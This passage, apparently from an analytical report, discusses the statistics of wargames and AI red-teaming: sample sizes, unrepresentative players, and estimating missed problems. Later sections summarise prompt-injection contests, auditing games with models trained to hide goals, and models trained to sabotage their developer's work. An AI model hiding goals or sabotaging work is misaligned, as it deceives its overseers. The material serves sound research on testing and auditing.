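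Five free plays show that both endings can happen, but not which is more common. If two of the five had escalated sharply, for example, the 95% interval for the escalation rate would run from 12% to 77%.

### Games designed for repetition

Some researchers design wargames to be repeated as experiments. They change one feature of the scenario, keep the rest the same and compare what many groups do. Erik Lin-Greenberg, for instance, ran a series of games in which an enemy shot down either a drone or a crewed aircraft, to test whether the risk of escalation differed.

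The International Crisis Wargame, one of the larger efforts, was designed to test whether cyberattacks on the systems that control nuclear weapons make countries more likely to use those weapons. Since its first play in May 2018, more than 500 people have taken part in over 100 plays in a dozen locations. Groups of four to six act as the cabinet of an invented country whose neighbour has seized a disputed region. Most players have experience in government, business or the military, or expertise in nuclear or cyber matters.

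Each group receives one of four versions at random. Its country may have a weakness in its own nuclear control system, a way into the enemy's, both or neither. A facilitator reads from a script and may not add to it. The group then agrees on a plan and ticks the plan's actions on a standard form, so researchers can compare plans across plays. Afterwards, the group plays a more serious version of the crisis, in which the neighbour has launched an invasion. The session takes about three hours.

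The game involves almost no adjudication, because each crisis consists of a single move and the first crisis has no effect on the second. This removes a large source of variation, but it also means the game can show only how groups first respond to a threat, not how a crisis escalates as two sides react to each other.

Even a hundred plays is a small number once the researchers divide them among four versions. The players in a group agree on one plan, so 500 players provide about 100 independent plans for each crisis, or roughly 25 for each version. With 25 groups in each, a comparison between two versions has an 80% chance of detecting a rise in nuclear use from 20% to about 56%, but would often miss a smaller rise. Pooling the versions to compare 50 groups with a weakness to 50 without one gives the same chance of detecting a rise from 20% to about 45%. Every group plays the milder crisis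 first, so any change in behaviour between the two crises could come from the greater danger or from practice.

SIGNAL is an online game designed to address the shortage of plays. *Experiences with SIGNAL* (Whetzel, Fabian and Lakkaraju, 2021) describes its development at Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. Three players each lead a country and play cards to take military action, including nuclear and cyber attacks, or to build towns and cities. They can also trade, sign treaties and send each other private messages. The software applies fixed rules without an umpire and records every action, so researchers can look up whether a game "went nuclear" and how early.

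The game had an audience of thousands, but people often waited several minutes to play because three of them were seldom online at once. The developers advertised set playing times, and some of them agreed to log in whenever a lone player was waiting. If someone lost their connection, a computer could take their place so the others could continue. A game against a developer or a computer is not quite a repeat of a game between three strangers, so researchers who want to pool the results have to record who or what filled each seat. Most of the sessions the researchers recorded for their studies used paid participants.

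A cheaper option is to have people play alone. Rohrer (2023), in *Validating the Microcosm in Experimental Wargaming*, suggests that each student in a class could play the same battle under the same rules, some using one battle plan and some another. This would soon produce a distribution of victories and casualties for each plan. Rohrer warns that repetition won't correct a game that leaves out something essential, and proposes testing the game on a historical battle whose outcome is known. A game that fails this test needs fixing before anyone repeats it many times, though a game that passes could still be wrong about other battles.

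### Is a wargame an experiment?

Wargamers disagree about whether wargames should be used for analysis. Peter Perla, who wrote *The Art of Wargaming*, thinks that games should raise questions for mathematical analysis and military exercises to investigate. Ed McGrady argues that they work best as storytelling, not as a method of analysis. Jon Compton wants analysts to build games on tested models and have a small group play them repeatedly. Cancian and colleagues followed Compton's approach.

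Perla and McGrady have a good case when a game is meant to change how the players think. They argue that a game's strength lies in letting people absorb an experience and be transformed by it. An officer who has watched a sound plan collapse may plan differently for years, whether or not another group's plan would have collapsed too. Such a game depends on surprise and on freedom to try anything, and a strict script reduces both. Experienced officials are also scarce, so a designer who needs a hundred groups will have to use a simpler game, less experienced players or both.

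Experimental wargamers can reply that simple games can still engage players. In surveys after the International Crisis Wargame, players appeared to care a great deal about the outcome, even though the countries were invented and the game had only one move. Their stronger argument is that experimental games help identify causes. If a group with a cyber weapon uses nuclear weapons and a group without the cyber weapon does not, the cyber weapon may have made the difference, or the first group may have had a more aggressive member. Randomly assigning many groups is the best way to tell these explanations apart, and insight from a single game cannot replace it.

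The usual objection to experimental games is that they may establish a cause in a world too simple to matter. Players deciding the fate of a country called "Our State" know nothing of its history and will not have to live with the result. The objection is fair, but players in a single elaborate game don't have to live with the result either. Realistic detail makes a game more convincing, but it doesn't show that the same outcome would occur again.

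Organisers can resolve much of this disagreement by saying whether they want a game to show that something is possible or to measure an effect. A single free-form game can reveal an option that nobody had considered, but a claim that a new weapon makes players escalate needs repeated plays, however rich the game. Cancian and colleagues similarly argue that problems arise when people design a game for one purpose and use it for another. Their own project falls between the two camps because they repeated the game and varied its assumptions but did not claim to have proved causation.

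The purpose also affects whether to hold one large game or several small ones. The Navy logistics game produced one outcome from over 200 participants, who could have produced forty by playing in groups of five. The large game was the right choice for finding out whether 40 organisations could work together, which a game with five people can't test. Forty small games would be far more informative about how a small group of decision-makers tends to react.

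Organisers who repeat a game have to account for what players learn from earlier plays. They can recruit new players each time, as NATO advises, but new players will bring different habits and knowledge. They can instead keep one experienced group throughout and discard its early plays, which reduces the effect of practice but shows only how that group behaves. If each group has to play two scenarios, half the groups can start with one and half with the other. Practice then affects both scenarios about equally, and the organisers can check how large the effect was.

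## How do small or unrepresentative groups of participants change the conclusions?

An exercise with too few participants gives an uncertain answer, which adding participants would improve. If the participants are unrepresentative, the answer is biased, and adding more people of the same kind makes it look more certain without reducing the bias.

Adding more participants from an unrepresentative group can make a study more misleading, because the estimate becomes more precise without becoming less biased. Suppose that 20% of teams of senior officials would escalate in some crisis, but 40% of student teams would. If four of ten student teams escalate, the 95% interval is 17–69%, which includes the officials' rate. If forty of a hundred do, the interval narrows to 31–50% and excludes it.

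Repeating games within one community may leave a shared error uncorrected for years. *Revisiting RAND's Russia Wargames After the Invasion of Ukraine* describes this kind of experience at RAND, an American research organisation. RAND researchers had spent eight years on games involving Russia, mostly about defending the Baltic states. In 2022 they met to discuss why Russian forces were doing worse in Ukraine than in the games. The mismatch may have come from the rules or force estimates rather than the players.

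### Sixty players, twelve outcomes

When each team agrees on one plan, as in the International Crisis Wargame, each team counts once, so sixty players in twelve teams produce twelve outcomes. If three teams escalate, the rate is 25%, with an interval of 9–53%. Counting fifteen escalating players out of sixty instead would overstate the evidence by narrowing the interval to 16–37%, about half the width.

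When games are two-sided, an exercise can produce fewer results than it has teams. Twelve teams playing each other in pairs produce six games, each with one winner.

Individual players can add information if they answer a questionnaire before they talk to each other. Once they have talked, teammates' answers tend to converge. With an intraclass correlation of 0.5 in teams of five, for example, the design effect is 3, so sixty answers carry as much information as twenty independent ones. An organiser with twenty more volunteers should therefore usually form four new teams rather than enlarge the existing ones.

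A German game that made headlines in February 2026 shows how easily people can focus on the number of players and overlook the number of outcomes. According to Meduza's *He played Putin and broke NATO in three days* (2026), nine people played the German government, three played the Kremlin, and four took other roles, such as NATO secretary general and Polish prime minister. The teams sat in separate rooms and gave orders to moderators, while referees applied a strict rulebook. In the scenario, Russia invents a humanitarian crisis in its exclave of Kaliningrad as a pretext for moving against Lithuania.

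Russia won the wargame, and Euromaidan Press presented the result as a fact about Germany in its headline, *Wargame reveals Germany would freeze as Russia seizes Lithuanian territory* (2026). Alexander Gabuev, director of the Carnegie Russia Eurasia Center, who played Putin, also described the result as a discovery that Germany's response would be inadequate.

Sixteen players produced one outcome, which is enough to warn that a German government could hesitate but not to show that it probably would. The game also can't show whether the nine German players were unusually slow or the three Russian players were unusually good.

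### When one player decides the game

The classic example of a dominant player is Georgy Zhukov, later a leading Soviet commander in the Second World War. In January 1941 the Soviet General Staff held two map games about a war with Germany. NATO's wargaming handbook describes the second as a rerun of the first with the sides swapped. Zhukov won first as the German side and then as the Soviet side, which suggests that the commander mattered more than the position.

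According to Urcosta's *The Red and Blue* (2024), the side that Zhukov commanded succeeded both times, but the second game wasn't a true rerun. The first, on 2–6 January, concentrated on the Baltic region and East Prussia. The second, on 8–11 January, was set further south, where Zhukov counterattacked through southern Poland towards Budapest. His opponents' mistakes also helped him, and the historian Pavel Bobylev thought the biggest was leaving his long supply lines alone.

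A real exchange of sides would have allowed the organisers to separate the player from the position. Let *a* be the advantage that the scenario gives the Soviet side, and *s* Zhukov's advantage over his opponent. The Soviet side's margin of victory is then

*a* − *s* when Zhukov plays the Germans, and *a* + *s* when he plays the Soviets.

The scenario's advantage to the Soviet side, *a*, is the average of the two margins, and Zhukov's advantage over his opponent, *s*, is half the difference between them. If the Soviet side lost by two points and then won by four, the scenario would favour it by one point and Zhukov would be worth three. But changing the theatre changes *a*, which leaves three unknowns and only two results. Even if the players had swapped sides in the same theatre, *s* would compare Zhukov with only one opponent, who might have been weak. And if every game were an even contest,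 a given player would still win both games a quarter of the time.

The two outcomes of the Soviet games came from about 87 people, 32 of them players and 55 technical staff. The organisers had also assumed that a Soviet division was one and a half times as strong as a German one, which critics rejected as unfounded. Replacing Zhukov with another commander would not have changed that assumption.

A player doesn't need Zhukov's talent to dominate a game. *Wargame Pathologies* (Weuve, Perla et al., 2004) describes a naval officer who exploited a flaw in a computer game called NAVTAG. He kept his ship's radars off until the computer switched from two-minute to thirty-second turns, which meant that missiles were coming. He then turned the radars on and fired at the missiles. Anyone who studied only the results might have attributed his success to the ship's excellent defences rather than to his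 knowledge of the software.

### What 153 novices could show

When participants work alone, each provides a separate outcome, but there may still be too few participants. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models help novices do difficult laboratory work, which matters for judging the risk of biological weapons. The trial had 153 participants with little or no laboratory experience. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use leading models from mid-2025 as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

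After eight weeks, four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) had completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The trial was too small to support the conclusion that AI doesn't help novices.

The power formula for comparing two rates shows why. With about 76 people in each arm, a trial has an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to roughly 22%, which is more than a tripling. (Under the one-sided test that Hong and colleagues used, the figure is about 20%.) A smaller benefit would often go unnoticed:

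| True success rate with AI, if the rate without it is 6.6% | People needed in each arm for 80% power |
|---|---|
| 22% | About 76 |
| 13.2% (doubled) | About 320 |
| 9.4% (1.4 times) | About 1,500 |

Hong and colleagues similarly calculate that their trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, to a success rate of about 12%. They had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to succeed. The trial would have been large enough at those rates, but novices found the work much harder than expert opinion and a pilot had suggested.

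A statistical model fitted to all the tasks together, allowing for differences in task difficulty and personal skill, estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.42. The 95% interval was 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both a moderate reduction and more than a doubling. The estimated probability of some benefit was 85.5%. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing the data, so it deserves less weight than a planned one, but it is a better summary than "no effect".

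The group with AI also did better at 21 of 22 intermediate steps, but a small early lead could carry through, because the same people attempted step after step and anyone who failed early was missing from the later ones. If the steps were instead independent coin tosses, the chance of a result that lopsided would be about one in 180,000. A model that accounted for the order of the steps put the probability that AI helped at between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

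The conclusions also depended on which participants were counted. When everyone was included, 68.8% of the AI group and 55.3% of the internet group succeeded on one task (p = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5% (p = 0.025), so leaving out 25 people made the difference statistically significant by the usual threshold. Counting everyone is generally safer because people who drop out of one group may differ from those who drop out of the other.

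Random assignment made the two groups comparable but not representative. The organisers recruited around Boston, 81% of the participants were undergraduates, and half came from biology-related fields. All of them could spare four hours a day for eight weeks. Someone with a stronger motive or more practice with AI might get more out of the same models, and newer models might help more. Hong and colleagues therefore warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate.

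### Who attacks AI systems

Public red-teaming contests attract far more people than a laboratory trial, but their results can still depend heavily on a few participants. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in which 464 participants tried to hijack AI agents with planted instructions. They made about 272,000 attempts and succeeded 8,648 times, an average of nearly 19 successes each. However, Dziemian and colleagues report that a small number of skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results.

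A few very active participants can have a large effect on the usual success rate, because it divides total successes by total attempts and so gives the most weight to the people who make the most attempts. In a hypothetical contest with 100 entrants, 95 are casual players who make 100 attempts each and succeed 1% of the time, and five are experts who make 2,000 attempts each and succeed 10% of the time. The contest's success rate is 5.6%, but it would be 1% without the experts.

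A standard confidence interval would treat the 19,500 attempts as independent and give a margin of about 0.3 percentage points. But another hundred people from the same pool might well include two experts or nine, and the rate would then be 3.6% or 7.0%. With 2,000 entrants, the proportion of experts varies less, and the rate would usually fall between 5.1% and 6.0%. A contest described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) had almost that many participants, who made about 1.8 million attempts. The precision of its results depends much more on the number of participants than on the number of attempts.

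Comparisons between models can also be skewed if experts prefer some targets to others. Dziemian and colleagues hid the models' names and gave each participant a random default model. Most models had between 130 and 160 attackers, and those with more attackers did not clearly have higher attack success rates. These precautions make it less likely that participants concentrated on one well-known model, but the best attackers may still have divided their time unevenly across models.

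Small professional teams face the opposite risk, that they may not include an expert. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) reports on a ten-day contest with 11 challenges. Of the 504 people who registered, 217 were active. About 98% of the active players solved the introductory challenge, but only about 34% solved the last. If a company hired three of those active players at random and they worked separately, there would be about a 29% chance that none of them could solve the last challenge, and the company might then report that the defence held.

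Organisers can improve those odds by choosing experienced people. For the tests in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), they invited 405 red-teamers, though not all became active. Applicants described themselves as newcomers, hobbyists or full-time bug-bounty hunters (people who find security flaws for rewards), and most of those invited had attacked language models before. Such a group is sensible for testing whether determined attackers can get through, but would be poor for estimating how often ordinary users see harmful replies.

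Pay also affects what participants do. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), an early study with paid crowdworkers, found that some reused a template asking for an insulting term that started with a given letter and described a given group. They could produce another attempt in seconds by changing the group or the letter. People paid per task have good reason to work this way, but a hundred such attempts test roughly one idea, so a success rate that counts them separately partly reflects how participants were paid.

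Participants' backgrounds can also affect which replies they consider harmful. A tester who doesn't recognise a regional slur can't flag it, and a layperson may miss a dangerous error in medical advice. Suppose one group of raters would flag 40% of a set of replies and another would flag 20%. A panel with four raters from the first group for every one from the second would flag 36% on average, while an evenly split panel would flag 30%. Adding more raters in the same proportions would not narrow the gap between the panels.

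### Do experts decide differently from students and the public?

Students are much easier to recruit than ministers and generals, so it matters whether the two groups make similar decisions. Wargame designers tend to think experience is important. Weuve and colleagues would let a former ambassador play the US president in a game about reorganising NATO, but not a junior naval officer. They argue that people in roles far above their experience miss the wider consequences of their choices and drift towards the details they know. Players who represent an enemy may make it think like their own side, or follow its official doctrine too rigidly.

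CSIS's Taiwan games offer some support for this view, because players who knew the Pacific corrected the starting forces and most of the newcomers' strategies were poor. But the games did not compare experts and novices under controlled conditions.

Survey experiments, by contrast, suggest that political elites and ordinary citizens often respond similarly. The political scientist Joshua Kertzer collected studies that ran the same experiment on both groups. In a typical experiment of this kind, half the respondents might read that an enemy has nuclear weapons and half that it doesn't. If the information reduces support for an attack by 20 points among officials and by 15 among the public, the two effects differ by 5 points. Guntermann and Lenz (2022), in *Replication of "Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior" by Joshua Kertzer*, report that Kertzer found a statistically significant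 difference in only 19 of 162 such comparisons, or 11.7%. This result held up in many of their robustness tests.

Kertzer found that much of the apparent gap between elite and public attitudes to foreign policy disappeared after he accounted for demographic differences. The abstract of his paper, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Are the elites worse than you think?* (2020), attributes many such gaps to the make-up of the two groups rather than to elites' expertise. If that is right, a panel of officials may differ from the public partly because of age, sex or education, and a wargame organiser who recruits by job title alone could mistake those effects for professional judgement.

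In five experiments, Curtis Bram also found that local politicians, state legislators and members of the public were about equally willing to entrench their own party's power when they had the chance. The tendency was stronger among committed ideologues and among politicians in closely fought districts, so which politicians take part could matter more than whether participants are politicians or members of the public.

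These studies are good evidence against the idea that elites reason completely differently from the public, but weaker evidence that the two groups reason the same way. A difference that isn't statistically significant may still be large if the sample is small, and elite samples usually are. With 100 officials and 1,000 members of the public, each split evenly between two versions of a question, the difference between the two groups' effects would have to be about 29 percentage points for a researcher to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The researcher would usually miss a difference of 15 points.

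The surveys also involve a simpler task than most crisis games. A respondent reads a short description and answers alone, while a player may have to argue with colleagues, work out which forces are available and deal with the consequences on the next turn. Expertise could therefore matter a great deal in a game even if it matters little in a survey.

Whether students can stand in for officials also depends on what the organisers want to measure. Suppose that giving a country a cyber weapon raises the escalation rate from 40% to 60% among students and from 10% to 30% among officials. An experiment with students would correctly estimate the weapon's effect on officials, a 20-point increase, but the students' escalation rates would be 30 points too high as forecasts of the officials' rates. Kertzer's comparisons give some reason to hope that effects carry over between groups in this way, but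 no reason to expect the underlying rates to match.

### Better recruitment, and what it can't fix

With few teams, chance can distort a comparison even after random assignment. Suppose four of twelve teams have unusually aggressive leaders, and the organisers randomly assign six teams to each of two scenarios. In 55% of possible assignments, one scenario gets at least three of the four aggressive teams. Organisers who can identify those teams beforehand can avoid this by randomly assigning two of them, and four of the other teams, to each scenario.

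Stratified recruitment applies the same idea at an earlier stage. The organisers decide which backgrounds matter and fill a quota for each, for instance four teams each of diplomats, military officers and elected politicians. Quotas work only for characteristics the organisers thought to include, and they don't remove differences between people who accept an invitation and people who decline. Weuve and colleagues tell designers to ask whether the players who turn up suit their roles. In the contest with 504 registrants, a description of everyone who signed up would have mostly described people who never played.

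Weighting can correct the balance afterwards, but it makes the result more sensitive to each team in an underrepresented group. Suppose there are ten teams of officers, four of which escalate, and two teams of diplomats, neither of which does. The overall escalation rate is 33%. If the organisers want officers and diplomats to count equally, they average 40% and 0% and get 20%. The two diplomat teams now carry half the weight, so if one of them had escalated, the weighted rate would have been 45%.

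The effective sample size, a standard measure of this loss, is

(sum of the weights)² ÷ (sum of the squared weights)

The effective sample size here is 6.7, so after weighting, the twelve teams are about as informative as seven. Weighting can't make up for a group with no participants. It also can't correct the mix of people within a team. If four officers and a diplomat agree on a plan, they have made one decision, and nobody can work out from it what four diplomats and an officer would have chosen.

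Having players exchange roles, as Zhukov did, helps to separate the effect of a strong player from that of a strong position, provided the scenario stays the same. The method suits small games with general roles. A diplomat can probably play either country's foreign minister but might not know enough to play an air commander, and the exchange would then add differences in competence to the differences the organisers were trying to measure.

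Recording participants' expertise takes little effort and lets analysts check whether experienced participants got different results. The record should include evidence such as years in a relevant job or previous successful attacks, not just self-description. But these checks need large samples. Hong and colleagues recorded prior biology experience and found no clear sign that it changed how much AI helped, but they could test this on only one task because too few people completed the others.

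For red-teaming contests, analysts can record which participant made each attempt and calculate the confidence interval by repeatedly drawing random samples of participants instead of attempts. They can also average participants' individual success rates. In the invented contest, this gives 1.45%, the rate for the average participant, instead of 5.6%, the rate for the average attempt. A company worried about skilled and persistent attackers should focus more on the experts' 10% success rate and try to recruit more than five experts.

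## Would another red team find the same problems?

Many red-team exercises produce a list of problems instead of a success rate. Testers might report eleven ways into a network, or thirty kinds of request that a chatbot should have refused. Another team with the same instructions would probably return a different list. Comparing the two lists gives a rough idea of how many problems both teams missed.

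### Estimating what two teams missed

Suppose one team finds 20 problems in a system and a second team finds 15, with 5 problems on both lists. The overlap is the number of shared problems divided by the number of distinct ones, which is 5 out of 30, or 17%. For more than two teams, researchers can average the overlap of every possible pair, a measure called any-two agreement. The usability researchers Morten Hertzum and Niels Ebbe Jacobsen developed it, according to MeasuringU's *Assessing Interrater Reliability in UX Research*. They had considered kappa, a common measure of agreement between judges, but it doesn't suit lists of findings because it also counts the cases in which both judges say no, and nobody knows how many problems both teams missed.

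The low overlap suggests that they missed a lot. The first team's 20 problems can serve as a test of the second team, which found 5 of them, or a quarter. If it found a quarter of everything else too, then its 15 problems are a quarter of the total, and the total is 60:

total ≈ (first team's problems × second team's problems) ÷ shared problems

This method is called capture–recapture because ecologists use it to estimate animal populations. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and count the marked fish in the next catch. The simple formula tends to overestimate the total when few fish appear in both catches. A standard correction adds one to each of the three numbers and subtracts one from the result, which gives (21 × 16 ÷ 6) − 1, or 55. By either estimate, the two teams missed about as many problems as they found.

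With only five shared problems, the estimate is very uncertain. One more shared problem would have lowered the simple estimate from 60 to 50, and one fewer would have raised it to 75. A method common in wildlife studies gives a 95% interval of about 39 to 100 around the corrected estimate.

### When the estimate is too low or too high

The formula allows one team to be better than the other, but it assumes that the teams work independently and that all problems are equally easy to find. The second assumption is almost never true. Suppose a system has 10 obvious problems and 90 obscure ones, and each team has a 90% chance of finding any given obvious problem and a 10% chance of finding any given obscure one. On average, each team finds 18 problems, and 9 of those are found by both, so the formula gives a total of 36 instead of 100. The estimate is too low because most of the problems that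 both teams find are obvious ones.

Teams that use the same tools or learned the same tricks will also share too many findings, which again makes the estimate too low. The estimate will be too high if the organisers send the teams to different parts of the system, or if the developer fixes the first team's problems before the second team starts. False alarms usually raise it too, since two teams rarely make the same mistake.

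Somebody also has to decide when two reports describe the same problem. Merging reports too readily lowers the estimate, and splitting them too finely raises it. Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026), in *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, call this decision the hardest part of scaling up their study, because AI models described the same flaw in different words or bundled several flaws into one report.

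Their study shows that estimates based on similar runs can be far too low. They had 24 set-ups, each an AI model with the software that runs it, look for security flaws in the source code of a real product. Each set-up scanned the code twice, and after review the researchers confirmed 265 distinct flaws. One small model, Gemma-4-31B, found 19 flaws in its first run and 23 in its second, including all of the original 19. From that overlap, capture–recapture estimates a total of 23, which would mean that nothing was left to find, but the other set-ups found 242 more.

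GPT-5.5 found 91 flaws in one run and 82 in another, with 62 in common, which gives an estimated total of 120, less than half of the 265 known flaws. Rerunning a model can at best estimate how many flaws that model would eventually find with that method. High overlap between teams is therefore reassuring only if they work in different ways, while low overlap is a sign that problems remain. The most productive set-up found only 160 of the 265 flaws over its two runs, and 38 flaws turned up with one model alone.

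### What usability testers learned

Usability researchers faced this question decades earlier. They look for features of a product that confuse people, either by watching users or by asking specialists to inspect it. Nielsen and Landauer (1993), in *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems*, described progress with a discovery curve:

share found = 1 − (1 − λ)^*n*

Here *n* is the number of evaluators or test users, and λ is the chance that any one of them reveals a given problem. The formula gives the chance that at least one of them reveals it. Across eleven studies λ averaged 0.31, and at that rate five people would reveal 84% of the problems, but λ varied widely. For one banking system it was 0.21 among evaluators with no usability training, 0.38 among usability specialists, and 0.58 among specialists who also knew that kind of interface.

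Many practitioners concluded from this that five users find about 85% of all problems. MeasuringU's *Will Five Users Really Find 85% Of All Usability Problems?* explains that this holds only for problems that affect at least 31% of users. Five users have a 23% chance of revealing a problem that affects 5% of users.

As with at-least-once rates, using one average λ for problems of unequal difficulty gives too high a figure. In the invented system with 10 obvious problems and 90 obscure ones, the average λ is 0.18:

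| Teams | Share found, by the formula with λ = 0.18 | Share actually found, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 18% |
| 2 | 33% | 27% |
| 5 | 63% | 47% |
| 10 | 86% | 69% |
| 20 | 98% | 89% |

The first two teams find nearly all the obvious problems, leaving the obscure ones for later teams. The error can be worse when organisers don't know λ and have to estimate it from the findings, as they do in practice. Each of the first two teams finds half of the problems the other finds, so the organisers would put λ at 0.5 and conclude that the two teams had found 75% of all the problems, when they had actually found 27%.

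One of Nielsen and Landauer's own cases shows signs of this. Fifteen users of an office software package revealed 145 problems, and the fitted curve gave a total of 166. But 76 of the 145 turned up for only one user, while the curve predicts about 50 such problems. So many one-off problems suggest a long tail of obscure ones, and the true total may well be above 166.

Evaluators can also disagree about the same evidence. Jacobsen, Hertzum and John (1998), in *The Evaluator Effect in Usability Tests*, had four evaluators analyse the same four videotaped sessions. Between them, they reported 93 problems, of which only 20% were reported by all four evaluators and 46% by only one. Since every evaluator watched the same sessions, the differences came from what each noticed and considered a problem.

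The evaluators agreed more on severe problems, 41% of which were found by all four and 22% by only one. Red teams may not see the same improvement. A usability problem is often severe because it gets in many users' way, which also makes it easy to spot, but a chatbot's most dangerous answer may come only after a very unusual request.

Hertzum and Jacobsen's review, *The evaluator effect*, covered eleven studies and found the same pattern among novices and experienced evaluators, and for simple and complex systems. Any-two agreement ranged from 5% to 65%, as MeasuringU's *The Value of Multiple Evaluators in Heuristic Evaluations* reports. When evaluators choose their own methods, tasks and users, MeasuringU's *Is What You See What You Get?* suggests expecting about 17%. If two teams are independent and equally thorough, and all problems are equally easy to find, those figures would imply the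 following coverage:

| Overlap | Share each team finds | Share they find together |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 18% |
| 17% | 29% | 50% |
| 65% | 79% | 96% |

Real coverage is probably lower, since some problems are always harder to find than others.

### Counting the findings that only one person made

Professional hackers differ in what they find at least as much as usability evaluators do. For *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) paid ten security professionals to attack a university's live network of about 8,000 machines and asked each to spend at least ten hours on it. Each tester found between 3 and 13 valid vulnerabilities, and together they found 49 different ones. Most testers found the same two, but most of the others were each found by only one or two people. Part of the reason is that nobody could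 cover such a large network in ten hours.

How much would an eleventh tester have added? The Good–Turing estimate answers this kind of question with a simple division. The chance that the next observation will be of a new kind is roughly

number of kinds seen exactly once ÷ number of observations

To see why, imagine that one observation, picked at random, had come last. If it was the only one of its kind, it would have been a discovery. The share of observations that are the only one of their kind is therefore a reasonable guess at how often the next observation will be a discovery.

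The ten testers made 69 valid reports between them. If "most" testers means at least six, the two common vulnerabilities account for at least 12 reports. That leaves at most 57 reports for the other 47 vulnerabilities, so at least 37 of those appeared in only one report. Since 37 is 54% of 69, more than half of an eleventh tester's findings would probably have been new. For a tester with an average number of findings, that is about four vulnerabilities.

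Ecologists use this estimate to judge how many species in a forest they have yet to see. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) brought it to fuzzing, in which one program feeds another millions of random inputs to try to crash it. Here, a "species" is a path that an input takes through the program's code. After 12 hours of fuzzing an image-processing library, 63.6 million inputs had followed 4,944 paths, and 447 of those paths had come up exactly once. The chance that the next input would take a new path was therefore about 447 ÷ 63.6 million, or one in 142,000.

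No input had crashed the library by then. A crash would have counted as a new path, so one in 142,000 is also an estimated upper limit on the chance that the next input would cause a crash. After 24 hours, the limit had fallen to one in 1.3 million. Reporting this limit is more useful than reporting only that the fuzzer found no crashes, but like the estimates of rare language-model outputs, it applies only to the kind of input tested.

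A related formula, the Chao estimator, uses the number of paths seen once and the number seen twice to estimate how many exist in total. Its estimate was less steady, falling from about 6,400 paths after 12 hours to about 5,200 after 24. By the end of a week the fuzzer had found 5,392, which exceeded the second estimate. The formulas assume that every input comes from the same source, but the fuzzer adapts by generating more inputs like those that found new paths. Even so, in tests on six programs, Böhme found that the estimates were reasonably accurate and improved with more inputs.

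Human red-teamers adapt even more. If they keep reusing one trick that works, as some crowdworkers did with a template, the Good–Turing estimate falls towards zero even though nobody has looked for other problems. Counting each kind of problem once per tester, as in the example with the ten professionals, avoids this particular error.

### What audits of AI models show

No published study seems to have given two red teams the same AI system and compared the problems they found. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's public models and published their findings in parallel, but they did not set out to compare two teams' findings on one model. Outsiders can't easily make the comparison from published reports either. According to *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), the results organisations published varied considerably, largely because there was no reporting standard.

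The nearest evidence comes from auditing games, in which one group trains a flaw into a model and others try to find it. Because the organisers know what the flaw is, they can measure coverage directly instead of estimating it from overlap. Anthropic first ran such a game with teams of human researchers, who had to uncover the goal of a model trained to hide it. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) points out that people can't play the same game twice, because they already know the answer, and that there are too few expert auditors for meaningful statistics.

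Anthropic therefore had AI agents play the game again. An agent could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools, which examine the model's internal workings. It found the hidden goal in 13% of single runs, and often failed because it fixed on an early guess and stopped considering others. A program that ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings raised the success rate to 42%. Four independent runs would include at least one success 43% of the time, so pooling "many" runs helped less than one might expect. The agents may have shared the same wrong guesses, or the program may have failed to identify a right one. Anthropic also used this game while developing the agent, so both rates may be higher than the agent would achieve on other models.

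In the same project, a different agent found seven of ten behaviours that researchers had deliberately trained into test models. Its success rate on real problems could be higher or lower than 70%, because behaviours that arise by accident may be easier or harder to find.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) showed that the way researchers implant a behaviour affects how often an investigator finds it. The researchers trained 56 models, four for each of 14 hidden behaviours, and used a different training method for each of the four. An AI investigator then examined every model 16 times with each set of tools, and a run counted as a success if any of its ten final guesses was right. With the best tools, the investigator succeeded in 58% of runs overall. Its success rate with those tools was 87% on one group of models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing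 it, and much lower on models that had learned from examples.

*AuditBench* also shows that two auditors with similar averages can find different problems. With chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. When it could also read summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated auditing program, it succeeded in 30.9%. The results for two of the behaviours were much further apart:

| Hidden behaviour | Chat alone | Chat and Petri summaries |
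|---|---|---|
| Deferring to users | 17 of 64 runs | 41 of 64 runs |
| Concern for animal welfare | 60 of 64 runs | 37 of 64 runs |

The investigator could still chat freely in the second condition, so the summaries seem to have shifted its attention from some behaviours to others. Human teams with different tools or habits could plausibly diverge in the same way, and a reader could not tell this from their overall success rates.

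A team can also find a problem and then leave it out of its report. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two harmless ones. Petri was used to run about 2,100 test conversations with the models. Its summaries of individual conversations almost always flagged the sabotage, but its overall reports and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The harmless models also misbehaved in minor ways, and the clear cases were overlooked among thousands of conversations.

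A researcher who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits then read the most suspicious conversations and classified all five models correctly within two hours. This result comes from one auditor, and nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide, so another auditor might have done worse.

Galea Curmi and Wilde saw a similar loss when AI models reviewed their own findings before reporting them. In the runs the researchers checked, the models discarded about one in ten valid findings. Two teams' reports can therefore overlap less than their discoveries did, and organisers can check for this if they keep the raw records.

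## Can language models replace the players so that a scenario can be run hundreds of times?

Language models can play every role in a wargame, so organisers can run a game overnight as many times as their budget allows, whereas games with human players can be repeated only a few times. But the extra runs provide evidence about how the model behaves, and most people who commission a wargame want to know about people.

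### How a model-played wargame works

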